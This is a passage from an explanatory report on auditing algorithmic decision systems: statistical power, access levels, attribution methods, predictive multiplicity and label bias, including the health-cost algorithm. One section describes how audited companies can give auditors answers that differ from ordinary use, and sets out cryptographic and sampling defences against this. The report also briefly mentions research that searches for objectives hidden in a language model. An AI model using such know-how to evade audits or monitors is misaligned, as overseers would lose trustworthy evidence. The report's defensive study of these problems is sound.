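The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The term in square brackets measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference. The formula gives about 1,450 applicants per group, or 2,900 in all. Because the difference is squared, halving it would roughly quadruple the number of applicants needed.

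Many employers have far fewer than 1,450 applicants from a small minority. With 100 applicants in each group, the auditor would detect this difference only about 11 per cent of the time. She would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the second group's rate were as low as 7 per cent. More applicants from the larger group would help, but even with unlimited data on that group, she would need about 660 from the smaller one to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the original difference.

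A finding of "no statistically significant difference" may therefore mean only that the group was small. Reporting the range of differences that fit the data is more informative. If the auditor saw rates of 20 and 16 per cent among 100 applicants each, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from a 15-point advantage for the first group to a 7-point advantage for the second.

The choice of null hypothesis also decides who bears the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes compliance, a company gains by handing over as little data as possible, because a small sample is rarely enough to prove a violation. If she presumes non-compliance, the company has a reason to provide more. Local Law 144's rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but do not specify the null hypothesis. As Cen and Alur note, a test can reject a null hypothesis but never confirm it, so an auditor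 who presumes compliance might collect data indefinitely without getting a significant result from a fair employer.

If the presumption were reversed, many fair small employers could never prove that they comply. Suppose the rule allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points, and an employer shortlists exactly 20 per cent of each group. By a similar calculation, it would need about 1,100 applicants per group to have an 80 per cent chance of proving that it complies.

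An auditor who can query the system can save effort with a sequential test, which checks the evidence after every query and stops when it is strong enough. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris tried this in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) on neural networks that predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They defined a violation as a gap of more than 5 percentage points between the shares of men and women whom the model predicts to be high earners. After each query, their program compares the best explanation of the results so far that involves a violation with the best one that does not. It reports a violation once the first makes the results 16 times as likely as the second does, and compliance once the second makes them 4.75 times as likely as the first does. If it reaches neither threshold within 4,000 queries, the audit is inconclusive.

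The table gives the average number of queries for two of the networks, both of which broke the rule. Raw scores are a network's outputs before it converts them into probabilities.

| True gap | Decisions only | Probability scores | Raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| 9 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |

An auditor saves many queries when the violation is obvious. With the smaller gap, a quarter of the decision-only audits ended without a verdict, while a conventional test that always used 4,000 queries was right every time. Results were worse for another criterion, which compares how often the model correctly identifies high-earning men and women. For two networks with a true gap of about 8 points, 70 to 80 per cent of decision-only audits were inconclusive.

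Using scores seems to speed up the audit, but those versions test for a gap in average scores, which is not quite what the rule covers. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also do not claim exact limits on either kind of error. A sequential test is still limited to the real applicants on record, so an auditor with records of only 100 people from a minority will run out of data.

### How much access is enough?

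Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to test, so the results depend on the auditor's guesses about which ones matter. She cannot examine parts of the system separately, such as a model and the filter that screens its output. Even when she finds a fault, she learns little about how to fix it.

Casper and colleagues answer the concern that fuller access would leak trade secrets by pointing to other industries that manage this risk. International inspectors visit nuclear plants, and financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements. An AI company could let auditors work in a secure room on its premises, or run their analyses on its own servers without letting them copy the model. They concede that nobody has yet designed a remote system that is both flexible enough for rigorous auditing and fully secure.

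Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs. Data, code and training procedures are compatible with many different models, while a query tests the one the company has built. A black-box test also reveals few secrets, can include situations that have not yet arisen, and still works after the company redesigns its model. They think whether an auditor needs more access depends on what she is trying to establish. Local Law 144 concerns selection rates, so they doubt that an auditor needs anything beyond black-box access and a realistic set of applicants.

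The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal what developers intended, whether they followed good practice or why the system failed a particular person. They cite Casper and colleagues on the value of deeper access for correcting faults. Casper and colleagues recognise that an auditor with only the surrounding documents cannot test the system's behaviour. Neither group would let a company provide documents instead of a working model.

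However, Casper and colleagues want auditors to have more access whenever the public needs closer scrutiny, whereas Cen and Alur want a specific reason for each increase in access, because access brings costs and risks. The difference partly reflects the systems they have in mind. Much of the evidence in Casper and colleagues' paper concerns large general-purpose models, where the concern is rare but serious failures. Cen and Alur's main example is a hiring tool that has to meet a numerical standard.

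For most narrow systems, the choice between black-box and white-box access depends on whether the question is about averages or about every possible case. An auditor can estimate an average selection rate from a random sample however complicated the model is, so Cen and Alur are right that seeing the parameters would add little. But an auditor cannot use a sample to rule out a certain kind of mistake entirely, and there Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access is stronger. Judging whether a label was a sensible choice requires documents and people to question, whichever kind of access the auditor has.

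Cen and Alur go too far when they write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. They themselves later list manipulation as an unsolved problem.

### Can the auditor trust the answers?

An audited company may not behave under audit as it does in ordinary use. Researchers have proposed several defences, none of which is complete.

One way for an auditor to detect answers that aren't genuine is to test the company's model on cases she already knows the answers to. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, suppose that she has collected her own cases with known correct answers. She checks the company's answers for fairness and counts how many are wrong. If there are more errors than an honest model should make, she has reason to suspect that the answers are not genuine.

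The auditor must keep her data secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that knows what she expects can always appear both fair and honest. Even then, the method detects nothing if her data show no difference between the groups. In experiments with up to 5,000 cases, it worked well when the task was to tell whether someone in a photograph was smiling, because good models rarely get this wrong and the auditor could set a strict limit on errors. On harder tasks, such as predicting employment from census data, some unfairness could go undetected even with the largest samples.

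Another defence is to hide which test cases the auditor checks. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose that the auditor and the company first agree on a long list of cases. The company records its model's answer to each one and gives the auditor a cryptographic commitment, a short code that would expose any later change to the answers. The auditor then retrieves the answers to a random selection of cases, using a technique that hides her selection from the company and the remaining answers from her.

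This ensures that the answers do not depend on the auditor's selection and do not change once the company has committed to them. It does not ensure that they match what ordinary users get. To check that, the auditor needs some cases whose ordinary answers she already knows, perhaps because she obtained them through the company's public service. If a share *s* of the recorded answers is not genuine and she has *k* known answers that the company cannot recognise, her chance of catching at least one discrepancy is

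1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

If one recorded answer in 20 is not genuine, an auditor who checks 50 of them against known answers has about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one such answer, but the chance is only 5 per cent if one in 1,000 is not genuine.

Godinot and colleagues calculate that their method often roughly doubles the chance of detection compared with an ordinary black-box audit of the same size. For a model trained on the COMPAS data and audited for racial differences, 50 known answers raised that chance from 68 to 90 per cent. Small groups are hard to protect even when the auditor controls the test. For a hate-speech model whose smallest language group made up only 8 per cent of the cases, the chance rose from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent.

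Other researchers use zero-knowledge proofs, which allow a company to prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. Such a proof can guarantee that a fairness figure came from the model the company committed to. It doesn't show whether the company uses that model on the public, unless it also covers live decisions, as some recent versions do. Godinot and colleagues add that these methods need the company's cooperation and can require a lot of computing. Auditors can also rely on secure hardware that protects the test from interference, but they must trust the manufacturer.

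Even an honest audit goes out of date when the company changes its model or different people start to apply. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore want auditors to monitor systems continuously. But repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who runs a separate test each month at the 5 per cent level has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the system is fair throughout. She can keep that chance low by demanding stronger evidence each time, but each test will then need more cases.

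## Why is it hard to read the reasons for a decision from a learned model?

People call an algorithm a black box for at least three reasons, which Jenna Burrell distinguished in a 2016 article. The owner may keep the algorithm secret. The people it affects may lack the training to understand it. Or the model may be so complex that even a specialist with a full copy cannot say why it produced a particular result. A court order can end the secrecy and an expert witness can supply the missing expertise, but neither solves the problem of complexity.

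COMPAS, the reoffending tool that ProPublica criticised, is a black box mainly because it is secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes from its documentation that people could read the model if its owner published it. A neural network can be hard to read even when all its parameters are available. Suppose the benefit office's model takes 20 inputs and passes them through two layers of 100 units, each of which adds up weighted signals from the layer before. This small network has 12,301 parameters. A recent change of address feeds into all 100 units of the first layer, with a positive weight in some and a negative weight in others, and each of those units feeds into all 100 units of the second. An auditor with every parameter could still be unable to tell whether a move raises or lowers the score, because the effect can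 depend on the applicant's other 19 inputs.

### Dividing a score among the inputs

The usual response is feature attribution, which divides the model's output for one person among the inputs. Several popular methods rely on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of joint work. These methods treat the inputs as the workers and the output as the proceeds.

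Suppose the office's model has only two inputs, and gives these scores:

| | Regular income | Irregular income |
|---|---|---|
| No recent move | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Recent move | 0.10 | 0.40 |

An applicant who has moved and has an irregular income scores 0.40. Someone with neither feature scores 0.05, so there is a difference of 0.35 to divide. Start with neither feature and add them one at a time. If the move comes first, it adds 0.05, and the irregular income then adds 0.30. If the irregular income comes first, it adds 0.10, and the move then adds 0.25. The Shapley value of each input is its average contribution over the two orders:

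Move: (0.05 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.15

Irregular income: (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20

The two values add up to 0.35, the whole difference. This property is called completeness.

The answer depends on what the applicant is compared with. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, normally compares her with the average over a reference dataset. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is 0.175 overall, 0.25 for people who have moved, and 0.275 for people with irregular incomes. With these averages, the same calculation gives 0.10 for the move and 0.125 for the irregular income. Both pairs of numbers are correct Shapley values for the same person and model.

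She can't learn what she probably wants to know from either pair. If the move contributed 0.15, she might conclude that without it she would have scored 0.25, still above the office's cut-off of 0.2. In fact she would have scored 0.15, and the office would have paid her without a check. Half of the 0.40 comes from the combination of the two features. The Shapley calculation splits that amount between them, but removing either feature removes all of it.

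Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every combination of inputs. A model like Rotterdam's has far too many combinations to try, so software usually estimates them from a sample.

### Methods that give different answers

There are many other attribution methods. The simplest is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs for cases similar to the one being explained. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a reference case to the case being explained.

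Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. 21 of them had often seen two methods explain the same prediction differently. One described a loan refusal for which one method showed a past bankruptcy counting against the applicant and another showed it counting in the applicant's favour.

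The researchers then compared six methods on several models and data sets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for several defendants, so inputs that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. Agreement was generally worse on a German credit data set with 20 inputs. But on photographs divided into regions, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the regions almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90.

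Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a Shapley value describes a comparison with a reference group. But people use them interchangeably. In 86 per cent of responses to a survey that accompanied the experiments, people either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

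When explanation methods disagree, a company can choose the explanation that suits it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act treats explainability as essential but does not specify techniques for achieving it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

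### Explanations that ignore the model

An explanation can also look right even when it has little connection to the model. For images, attribution methods usually produce a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that supposedly affected the model's output. A doctor might use one to check whether a model that analyses scans relies on the tumour or on a label in the corner.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change completely. In a second test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a properly trained one.

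When the parameters became random, the maps from the gradient method changed, as they should. Those from guided backpropagation hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any learning. Integrated Gradients fell in between. The signs of its values changed, but a bird's outline was still visible after much of the network had become random, so someone judging by eye could have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

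*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the images used. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. The verdict on guided backpropagation is therefore less certain than it first seemed. But the paper accepts the principle behind the test, that a map cannot explain a model it does not depend on.

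### Why an attribution can be no better than a guess

A mathematical result from 2022 shows that the problem goes deeper than a few badly designed methods. Suppose an applicant works 20 hours a week and has a score of 0.30. She wants to know whether working more hours would lower it. Consider two models that use only hours worked, with scores that follow straight lines between these points:

| Hours worked | 0 | 20 | 40 |
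|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Score from model B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Suppose half the people in the reference data work 0 hours and half work 40, so the average reference score is 0.20 under both models. Because there is only one input, a method with the completeness property must assign it the whole difference between the applicant's score and the average, which is 0.10 in both cases. More hours would raise her score under model A and lower it under model B, but someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell which model produced it.

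Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can happen for any person and any input under certain conditions. The attribution method must be complete and linear. Linear means that when a model adds up separate contributions from its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. The input must be able to take a range of values around the person's own, and some of the reference data must lie outside the range that the question is about. Finally, the type of model must be flexible enough to behave near this person in a way unrelated to how it behaves elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but a formula that adds up points is not.

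Under these conditions, the theorem limits how well any rule can infer from an attribution whether a model's score rises or falls with the input. The rule's worst-case chance of being right about a model whose score rises and its worst-case chance of being right about one whose score falls add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

This result concerns the worst case, and attribution might work better on the models that companies train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets. They used attributions to judge whether increasing an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably, and no method did well on images. *Sum-of-Parts*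 (2023) proves that attribution can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and suggests attributing the output to groups of inputs instead.

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model. To find out whether an input matters, an auditor can try random values of it and see whether the score moves. Let δ be the range of values she tries, ε the smallest change in the score that she cares about, and *L* the fastest rate at which the score can change. If the input does matter, the chance that *n* queries reveal this is at least

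1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L*δ))ⁿ,

and she never gets a false alarm. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and *L* = 1, five queries give a 92 per cent chance. The cost rises steeply when inputs can act in combination, and a similar check on ten inputs together takes about 20,000 queries. That is still feasible for many models. For a yes-or-no input such as a recent move, the auditor only has to flip it and look at the new score, which is the paired test from the previous section.

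An auditor can query a network to learn what would change the result, but not how the network computes it. Finding out how requires tools that examine the network's internal activity, such as the classifier that Casper and colleagues suggest for detecting traces of a user's politics. A later section describes experiments in which researchers used such tools to look for objectives deliberately hidden in a language model.

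### When the data support more than one basis

Even a perfect explanation of a model might not explain much about the world, because the same data can support many different models. Suppose the benefit office's website could not handle changes of address, so the fifth of applicants who had moved applied on paper and the rest applied online. Inspectors found overpayments in 30 per cent of the movers' applications and 5 per cent of the others.

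In these records, moving and using a paper form always coincide. A model can rely on either of them, or on both, and fit the data equally well. Now suppose the office improves its website, so that movers can apply online, and some people who haven't moved choose paper. Three models that were identical on the old data would give these scores:

| Model relies on | Moved, paper | Moved, online | Not moved, paper | Not moved, online |
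|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Form only | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Both equally | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.05 |

With a cut-off of 0.2, the first model flags everyone who has moved, the second flags everyone who uses paper, and the third flags only people who have done both. The office could not have chosen between them by testing accuracy on old records, because those records included only applicants who had done both or neither.

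Attribution can make the models look more similar than they are. One version of SHAP calculates an input's effect by averaging the model's scores over the people in the data who share that input. In the old records, everyone who used paper had moved, so their average score under the first model is 0.30. Such an applicant scores 0.20 above the overall average of 0.10, and this version of SHAP credits half of that difference to the paper form, which the first model never uses.

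D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. They trained the same systems repeatedly, changing little except the random starting numbers, then tested the resulting models under new conditions.

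One system predicted sudden kidney damage from hospital records. Doctors diagnose the condition from a blood test. Most patients have this test as part of a morning routine, but those who need closer monitoring may have extra tests at other hours. A model can therefore learn from the hospital's testing schedule as well as from the test results. Researchers trained 15 versions of the model, using three types of network unit, and all did about equally well on ordinary test data. They then shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The models got worse, some much more than others, so they had relied on the schedule to different degrees.

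The other systems varied similarly. Ten versions of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. The researchers also trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are. All had similar accuracy, but the correlation between their judgements and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some versions relied on gender stereotypes far more than others, and accuracy gave little indication of which ones did.

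These models are old, but the result still matters to auditors because a company may retrain its model after an audit. Even if the company uses the same data and code, the auditor cannot assume that the new model reaches its decisions in the same way.

### How often equally good models disagree about a person

The three benefit-office models' predictions matched for every person in the old records. But models that are equally accurate overall often give different predictions for people in the data used to train them. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this predictive multiplicity and illustrate it with 100 cases and two yes-or-no features. The correct answer is yes for the 50 cases with exactly one of the features, and no for the 50 with both or neither. Rules that add up points for each feature can get at most 75 cases right. There are four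 ways to do this, and each gets a different group of 25 wrong, so every person's result depends on which of the four rules someone happens to pick.

Marx and colleagues measure the problem in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the organisation switched to a single competing model. In the example, ambiguity is 100 per cent and discrepancy is 50 per cent.

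Accuracy limits discrepancy. When two models give opposite yes-or-no answers about a person, one of them must be wrong, so the share of people they disagree about cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. The benefit office's rule was wrong in 18 per cent of cases, so a different rule with the same error rate could disagree with it on up to 36 per cent of applicants.

On ProPublica's COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues looked at models up to 1 per cent less accurate than the best one. Switching to one of these could change more than 17 per cent of predictions, and 44 per cent of defendants would get a different prediction from at least one of them. Both figures describe the most extreme models the researchers' program could find, so two models picked at random would probably differ less. Even so, the data alone did not settle the classification of close to half of these defendants.

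The uncertainty can also differ between groups. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the method to risk scores. In its data on rearrests, ambiguity was 39 per cent for African Americans, 49 per cent for white people and 98 per cent for Hispanic people. Comparing error rates between groups would not reveal this, because the comparison covers only the model the organisation chose.

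More recent models have the same problem. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) studies it in language models adapted to classify text and tables of data. The paper proposes running several equally accurate models on each case and combining their predictions. The system sends the case to a human expert if the combined prediction is close to the cut-off, or if small changes to the input make the individual models' predictions vary a lot. In the paper's experiments, this left far fewer wrong predictions unchecked than relying on one model did, and sent only moderately more cases to the expert. But it cannot catch every error, since the models may all agree on a wrong prediction, which is quite likely if they all learned from the same faulty records.

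A decision still has an explanation under predictive multiplicity. The office's model performs a definite calculation, and it may be true that the model relies on recent moves. But the data may not support the further claim that a move is a better reason for suspicion than a paper form. Marx and colleagues argue that people whose result depends on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the prediction.

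### The case for models that people can read

If many models are equally accurate, one of them might be simple enough to read, and Rudin argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should look for it instead of trying to explain a complex one. She points out that a separate explanation cannot match a complex model perfectly, because if it did, the organisation could use the explanation instead. If an explanation is right for 90 per cent of cases, nobody knows whether a given person is in the other 10 per cent.

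An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well but misidentify the factors the model uses. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that includes race could approximate a model that uses only the other two.

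Her best-known evidence is a set of rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if he is a man aged 18 to 20, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or if the person has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. CORELS finds such rules by minimising

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

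where λ is the loss of accuracy that the user will accept to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Rudin reports that these three rules are as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, and have similar rates of both kinds of error. The three rules also leave less room for data-entry mistakes. If clerks enter each of 130 answers wrongly 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error. A judge who reads the rules can also see that they ignore the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

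However, the comparison does not show that complex models have no advantage, because COMPAS, by Rudin's own account, is secret rather than complicated, and experts designed it by hand without machine learning. Other studies she cites provide better evidence. In these, standard machine-learning methods and readable models predicted reoffending about equally well for many types of crime. In her own work on failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Her team could read the models, which helped them find mistakes in the data, and correcting these mistakes improved the predictions more than changing the method would have.

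Rudin limits the claim to data whose inputs are already meaningful, such as age or income. Most of the benefit office's data are like this, and Amsterdam chose a readable model for its own welfare system. But someone or something must first turn a scan or the text of a CV into meaningful inputs. Rudin thinks designers can make image models partly readable without losing accuracy, but she accepts that "readable" is much harder to define for images. Krishna and colleagues take the more common view that complex models such as neural networks are often more accurate, which is why people want explanations for them.

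Readable models also have practical drawbacks, some of which Rudin concedes. Finding the best short set of rules is a hard computational problem, although CORELS solved it for the Florida data in under a minute, and it takes expertise that many organisations lack. A company also can't easily charge for each use of three rules that anyone can copy. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others which found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at noticing and correcting the models' mistakes.

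Making a model readable does not remove predictive multiplicity either. The models that Marx and colleagues compared on the COMPAS data were all linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and are among the easiest models to read. A defendant could understand exactly why one of these models classed him as high-risk and still find that another, equally readable and almost as accurate, did not.

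Rudin suggests two laws. The stricter one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs as well. The milder one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable alternatives are. The milder law is easier to defend because it doesn't assume that Rudin is right about accuracy. Under it, the benefit office would have to train a points formula alongside its neural network and publish both models' errors, so the public could judge whether the difference justified using a model it couldn't read.

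## How does an accurate model come to predict the wrong thing?

Even an accurate model leads to bad decisions if its label is a poor substitute for the goal.

Suppose a hospital runs a programme for patients who need extra care, and offers places to those it expects to cost the most next year. Two groups of patients, A and B, are equally ill. The hospital spends $1,000 a year per unit of need on group A but only $800 on group B, whose members live further away and miss more appointments. Its model predicts every patient's cost perfectly, and the programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $9,000.

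Patients in group A get a place if their need is at least 9,000 / 1,000 = 9, and those in group B if it is at least 9,000 / 800 = 11.25. A group B patient with a need of 11 is turned away, while a healthier group A patient with a need of 9 gets a place. The objective is misspecified because it ranks these two patients in the opposite order to the one the hospital wants. A more accurate model wouldn't help, since this one makes no errors.

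Researchers call this problem label bias. Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, a set of lecture slides, defines it using *Y*\* for the thing we want to know and *Ỹ* for the label. The label can be right on average, so that E[*Ỹ*] = E[*Y*\*], and still be too high for one group and too low for another:

E[*Ỹ* − *Y*\* | group A] > 0 and E[*Ỹ* − *Y*\* | group B] < 0.

In the example, suppose the groups are the same size and the hospital converts costs into need at the average rate of $900 per unit. A patient with a need of 10 would appear to have a need of 11.1 if they were in group A and 8.9 if they were in group B. The errors cancel out, so someone who checked only the overall average would find nothing wrong.

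Adding inputs can make a model worse at predicting the true outcome when it is trained on a label that stands in for that outcome, such as arrests in place of crimes committed. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show this in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. They advise leaving out an input if, given the other inputs, its correlation with the label has the opposite sign from its correlation with the true outcome.

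Adding distance from the hospital as an input could make a model better at predicting cost but worse at identifying need. Suppose two patients have the same diagnoses. One lives nearby, has a need of 10 and costs $10,000. The other lives far away, has a need of 11 and costs $8,800. A model that uses only diagnoses would predict the average, $9,400, for both, which is high enough for both to get a place. If the hospital adds distance, the model predicts both costs exactly, and the sicker patient loses her place because her predicted cost falls to $8,800.

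### The health-cost algorithm

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses a dedicated nurse and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to help choose patients. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms. They had a large teaching hospital's records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured. They could compare each patient's score for each year with their later diagnoses, test results and medical bills. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

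Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. Around the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

To estimate how much this affected the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They compared a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and gave the Black patient the place if that patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

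The second figure may be sensitive to the details of the simulation. *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, a set of slides by Mullainathan, who co-wrote the paper, gives 36.1 per cent for what seems to be the same exercise. The simulation also compares the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a real model would have to predict.

The gap came from the label, which was a patient's total medical costs in the following year. The algorithm predicted these costs from one year's insurance claims, about equally well for Black and white patients. Among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, though they had more emergency visits and dialysis.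 An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in spending. Poorer patients may struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work, even with insurance. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and some Black patients distrust the health system. In one trial they cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them to a Black doctor.

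### Training the same model on other labels

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data. All three used the same method and left out race, but each predicted a different label: total cost, avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest, in data held out of training.

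| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those chosen. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' predictive performance as notably similar, but the patients chosen by the chronic-conditions model accounted for about a quarter less spending than those chosen by the total-cost model. A hospital that only wanted to find expensive patients would therefore have a reason to prefer the total-cost model.

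Total cost is a questionable label even for a hospital that wants to save money. These programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, while increasing spending on services such as primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost is closer to what they can reduce. The model trained on it also found more of the chronic illness and selected more Black patients than the total-cost model did.

Predicting total cost was normal for the industry. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Bills are easy to obtain and measure precisely, but there is no single agreed measure of health.

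Doctors did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. If the hospital had enrolled the same share of patients at each score level but picked them at random, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised it to 26.9 per cent. Human review is a weak safeguard if the reviewer chooses from a list already shaped by the wrong label.

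After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. The manufacturer confirmed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores, with 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total. The two teams then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, and kept everything else the same. This cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

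That result shows that a new label can remove most of the bias in a test, but not that patients got better care. The 2019 paper says the collaborators hoped to include the improvement in a future version of the product, and Autor's slides, revised in December 2025, report no later developments.

### Why is a wrong label hard to notice?

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a badly measured proxy differs from other kinds of algorithmic bias and is harder to detect. Based on the hospital's figures, the algorithm would have passed several common checks, which helps explain the difficulty.

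Race was not an input, so a paired test on race would have found no difference. The scores were calibrated to cost in both groups. Black patients made up 12 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of those who automatically qualified, so they qualified about 1.6 times as often as white patients. They should have qualified even more often, because they were much sicker on average, but an auditor who compared only selection rates might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them.

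These checks compare predictions with the label or ignore outcomes. To find the error, an auditor needs a separate measure of what the label is supposed to represent. A later section covers statistical tests that use such a measure. Obermeyer and colleagues had one in the medical records. They also knew the algorithm's objective, which outside researchers usually don't, and their analysis did not require the model's parameters. With the records alone, they could have found that Black patients were sicker at the same score, but they could only have guessed why, and might have blamed poor data or a faulty training method. Because they knew the label was cost, they could test whether it explained the disparity and then try another label.

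The measure of health is also a proxy, since it counts only the conditions that doctors diagnosed. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a related problem called target specification bias. A doctor wants to know what a patient's diagnosis would be with prompt and accurate tests, but the records contain only the diagnoses that patients received. If Black patients saw fewer specialists, as their bills suggest, some of their illnesses may be missing from the records, and the real gap in health could be larger than the researchers found.

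A better label can also correct a bias in human judgement. Mullainathan describes a study of osteoarthritis in which disadvantaged patients reported more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays doctors had graded as equally severe. A model trained to copy the doctors' grades would have repeated this pattern. Researchers instead trained a model to predict each patient's reported pain from the X-ray alone, and its scores accounted for much of the difference in pain. The knees of disadvantaged patients apparently had damage visible on X-rays that the standard grading system missed.

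Autor gives examples from outside medicine. A high school's exam results and college admissions mostly reflect how affluent its pupils are, so they are a poor label for how much the school teaches. Credit scores predict outcomes related to income and therefore reproduce inequalities in pay. Low earners then pay higher interest, which can make their credit records worse.

### The UK's liver transplant score

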